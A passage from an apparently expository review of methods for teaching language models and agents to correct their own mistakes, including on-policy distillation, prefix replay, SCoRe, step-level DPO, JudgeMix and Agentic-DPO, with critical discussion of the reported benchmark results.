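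*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's predictions after a mistake as a mixture of continuing the faulty reasoning and going back to correct it. If the student has written 12 and then the wrong total, 17, the teacher may well predict 23 next, because 17 + 6 = 23. Matching the teacher would then train the student to continue from the wrong total instead of correcting it. When the student is stuck in a loop, the teacher may also predict the next repetition, so their predictions match and the training signal disappears.

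Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested on-policy distillation on problems the student found hard. They picked 904 maths problems that the student, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved at most 75% of the time, then trained it on them with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. None of the several versions of the method they tried improved accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, although the student's predictions kept moving closer to the teacher's during training.

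They conclude that this training often does harm, because all eight configurations they counted did worse than the untrained student. If training had no effect, the chance of eight results in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%. But this calculation assumes the tests were independent, and the configurations shared much of their setup. An unusually good score for the untrained student could also make several configurations look bad, and that score ranged from 40.0% to 46.7% across repeated tests. Three training runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −20.0, −6.7 and 0 points. The study is therefore better evidence that the method didn't help than that it did harm.

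The same training program raised a weaker model's accuracy on school maths from 43.6% to 48.2%, so it can work. Both the model and the difficulty of the problems were different, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Still, the hard-problem results are a reason for caution about Li and colleagues' divergence measurements, because a student can agree more with its teacher without solving more problems.

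### Shorter and replayed histories

If the teacher's advice gets worse as the student's text grows, one remedy is to cut the text short. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) trains only on the beginnings of the student's solutions, which it gradually lengthens. It closely matched the results of full on-policy distillation with 2 to 47 times less computation. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* shortens only the failed solutions, since the teacher is more reliable on the successful ones.

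Other methods change the student's text or the teacher. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists earlier work in which the teacher rewrites the student's solution, or the two models take turns writing tokens depending on how well they agree. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to finish solutions the student began. This treats the teacher as having its own exposure bias, because the teacher normally continues its own text rather than a weaker model's.

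*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the teacher can also give bad feedback when it and the student split the same text into different tokens. The teacher can then assign a very low probability to text it would have written itself, which penalizes the student for how it tokenizes a formatting marker.

*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* goes further and takes the whole history from the teacher. The program cuts a stored teacher run at some turn, the student writes the next action, and the teacher scores it. The program doesn't carry out the action, so training needs no tools or websites. The student therefore builds on its own output only within that single action.

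The paper justifies this with a bound on the difference between the loss in training and an ideal loss, which would use the student's own states and perfect targets. For each turn, the difference is at most

2B × (distance between training states and the student's own states) + (teacher's average error in the training states)

where B is the largest possible loss and the distance runs from 0 to 1. On-policy training makes the first term zero but can make the second large. Teacher histories do the opposite. The mismatch with the student's own states usually grows with every turn, so the program picks early turns more often, with a probability proportional to κᵗ for turn t. If κ is 0.8, it picks turn 10 about 13% as often as turn 1.

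Replay matched ordinary on-policy distillation or beat it, and each rollout was at least four times faster.

A follow-up, *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026), stores runs from several fixed versions of a model and adapts which histories it collects and replays. Replaying a student's old runs can also help. In *Teaching a Moving Student*, a 0.6-billion-parameter student averaged 29.4% on eight benchmarks after replaying its earliest runs, versus 26.5% when it kept producing new ones. This was the larger of two differences measured, and the student that replayed old runs also wrote longer answers (about 12,100 tokens instead of 8,300), which may explain part of the gain.

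### Rewards for correcting a mistake

Reinforcement learning can reward corrections directly, and it doesn't rely on a teacher that might mislead the student. The best-known example is SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model answers a question, then makes a second attempt without feedback on whether the first was correct.

A simpler approach would be to collect wrong first answers, pair each with a right second one and train the model to imitate the pairs. Kumar and colleagues found two problems with such offline data, which *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) summarises as distribution shift and behaviour collapse. Distribution shift means that the collected mistakes don't match the ones the model makes after training. Behaviour collapses when the model settles into giving its best answer first and then repeating it almost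 unchanged, which fits much of the data without teaching it to correct anything.

SCoRe therefore trains on the model's own answers, in two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage rewards correct second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's. This gives the model plenty of mistakes to correct and stops it from merely improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

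r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α sets the size of the bonus. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 1 + α, repeating a right answer earns 1, and spoiling a right answer costs α. Without the bonus, the model would earn just as much by never changing a correct first answer as by learning to fix wrong ones.

SCoRe always gives the model a second attempt, so the model doesn't have to decide when to go back. Later methods train models to notice errors while they are still working. Several combine imitation with reinforcement learning, but S3C-MATH uses only imitation, on 927,000 examples that include wrong steps inserted into correct solutions.

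*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, from August 2026, uses far less data. Its method has two stages, both based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one text over another. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one after a correct history. In the second, the history already ends with a wrong step. The model has to prefer a correction c, such as "12 is wrong, the total is 11", to a step w that builds on the error, such as 17. The loss is

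−log σ(β [log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − log(p(w)/p₀(w))])

Here p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correction becomes more likely relative to the continued error.

The second stage used 8,416 examples. It raised average accuracy on four sets of maths and science problems by 0.1 to 2.3 points over the first stage alone, in seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The largest gain came mainly from a set of only 272 questions. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the correction data, but the second stage also added training. All seven models learned from the same fixed set of errors, so most of the mistakes weren't their own. The small gains fit Kumar and colleagues' doubts about offline data, though the newer models also already corrected themselves more often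 and had less to learn.

### Leaving some mistakes in expert runs

Developers can also let an expert perform most of the task and keep a limited number of mistakes in the data. It is hard to tell whether the mistakes help without removing them and leaving everything else the same.

In *OpenMobile*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate Android phones. During data collection, a partly trained model acted until a monitor detected that it had gone off course, and then a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took over. They used loss masking to train the agents only on Gemini's steps. Cheng and colleagues compared this method with three other ways of producing runs. They counted the recoveries in 50 runs of each kind and tested the trained agents on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks.

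| Source of the training runs | Recoveries per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Learner only, successful runs | 0.10 | 33.8% ± 0.9 |
| Expert only | 0.42 | 44.8% ± 1.7 |
| Random switching | 0.64 | 45.1% ± 0.9 |
| Expert takes over after errors | 1.56 | 48.3% ± 1.3 |

The ranking is consistent with the idea that recoveries help, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, because the four methods also differ in which model chose the actions and how far the runs got. To isolate it, Cheng and colleagues would have had to train on the final dataset with the recoveries removed. That dataset was also used to train two different models, so at least one of them was trained on mistakes that weren't its own.

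In JudgeMix, the student proposes each action, and a judge, typically the expert model itself, checks whether it is sensible before the program carries it out. The program replaces rejected actions with the expert's, so the main runs contain only mistakes that the judge or the expert missed. To add practice in recovery, the program also carries out each rejected action in a side branch, records the resulting state and gets the expert's next action from there.

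Hsieh and colleagues tested the method without these extra states. The figures are the percentages of AppWorld tasks solved, for apps that appeared in the training tasks and for apps that didn't.

| Training data | 2 billion, familiar | 2 billion, new | 9 billion, familiar | 9 billion, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | 35.6 | 19.2 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| JudgeMix without recovery states | 33.4 | 18.3 | 77.5 | 68.2 |
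| JudgeMix | 40.9 | 23.3 | 78.7 | 69.8 |

The recovery states added 5 to 7.5 points for the small model and 1 to 2 for the larger one. Without them, JudgeMix did slightly worse than random mixing for the small model, even though the judge's guidance had raised the success rate of training runs by 27 points. Successful runs alone were evidently not enough. Random mixing may have held up so well because it leaves the student's mistakes in the history.

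Of the three methods, this one provides the most direct evidence that practice after a student's own mistakes helps. However, the recovery states also made the training set larger, and Hsieh and colleagues don't report a comparison with the same number of extra ordinary states. The expert also steps in immediately after the mistake, so the student gets no practice with errors that stay hidden for many turns.

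JudgeMix can also reduce the weight of steps the student already gets right. On AppWorld, the larger model did best when those steps had no weight, and the smaller model did best when they had half weight. A weak student may choose a correct action for poor reasons and still benefit from seeing the expert's reasoning.

In one of its two uses of mistakes, *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) has the student propose up to four actions at each state in an expert run. The program picks the most likely wrong action, and a DPO loss trains the student to prefer the expert's action. Although these mistakes are the student's own, they are never carried out or added to the history, so the student learns to avoid them but not to recover from them.

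Agentic-DPO worked well on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. A 9-billion-parameter model solved 21.7% of them after plain imitation, 23.8% when imitation also used varied versions of the expert data, and 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. Reinforcement learning reached 40.0%, but each training step took 13.6 times as long as in plain imitation, compared with 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO. A model can thus improve a lot by training on its own mistakes without practising the steps that follow them.

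The second kind of mistake is synthetic. The program inserts a wrong tool call into an expert run, such as a request for a product when the agent needs an order. The tool returns an error message, and the expert's next action begins with a note that the previous call failed. In one experiment, Chen and Yuille removed only these insertions from the method. The figures are percentages of correct tool calls, first on the standard test and then on one with altered instructions and tool descriptions.

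| Training | Qwen3.5-2B, standard | Qwen3.5-2B, altered | Gemma3-4B, standard | Gemma3-4B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without inserted mistakes | 89.2 | 78.5 | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| With inserted mistakes | 90.9 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 72.8 |

The inserted mistakes made little difference on the standard test but added about 7 points on the altered one, which renames tools, adds irrelevant ones or rearranges the instructions. The altered test scores a single action and doesn't put a mistake in the agent's history, so the gain is in handling unfamiliar prompts. The ablation isolates the effect of the synthetic mistakes, but it doesn't measure recovery. Even a test with similar failed calls wouldn't show whether the agent can find an error that no tool reports, because the error message reveals the mistake.
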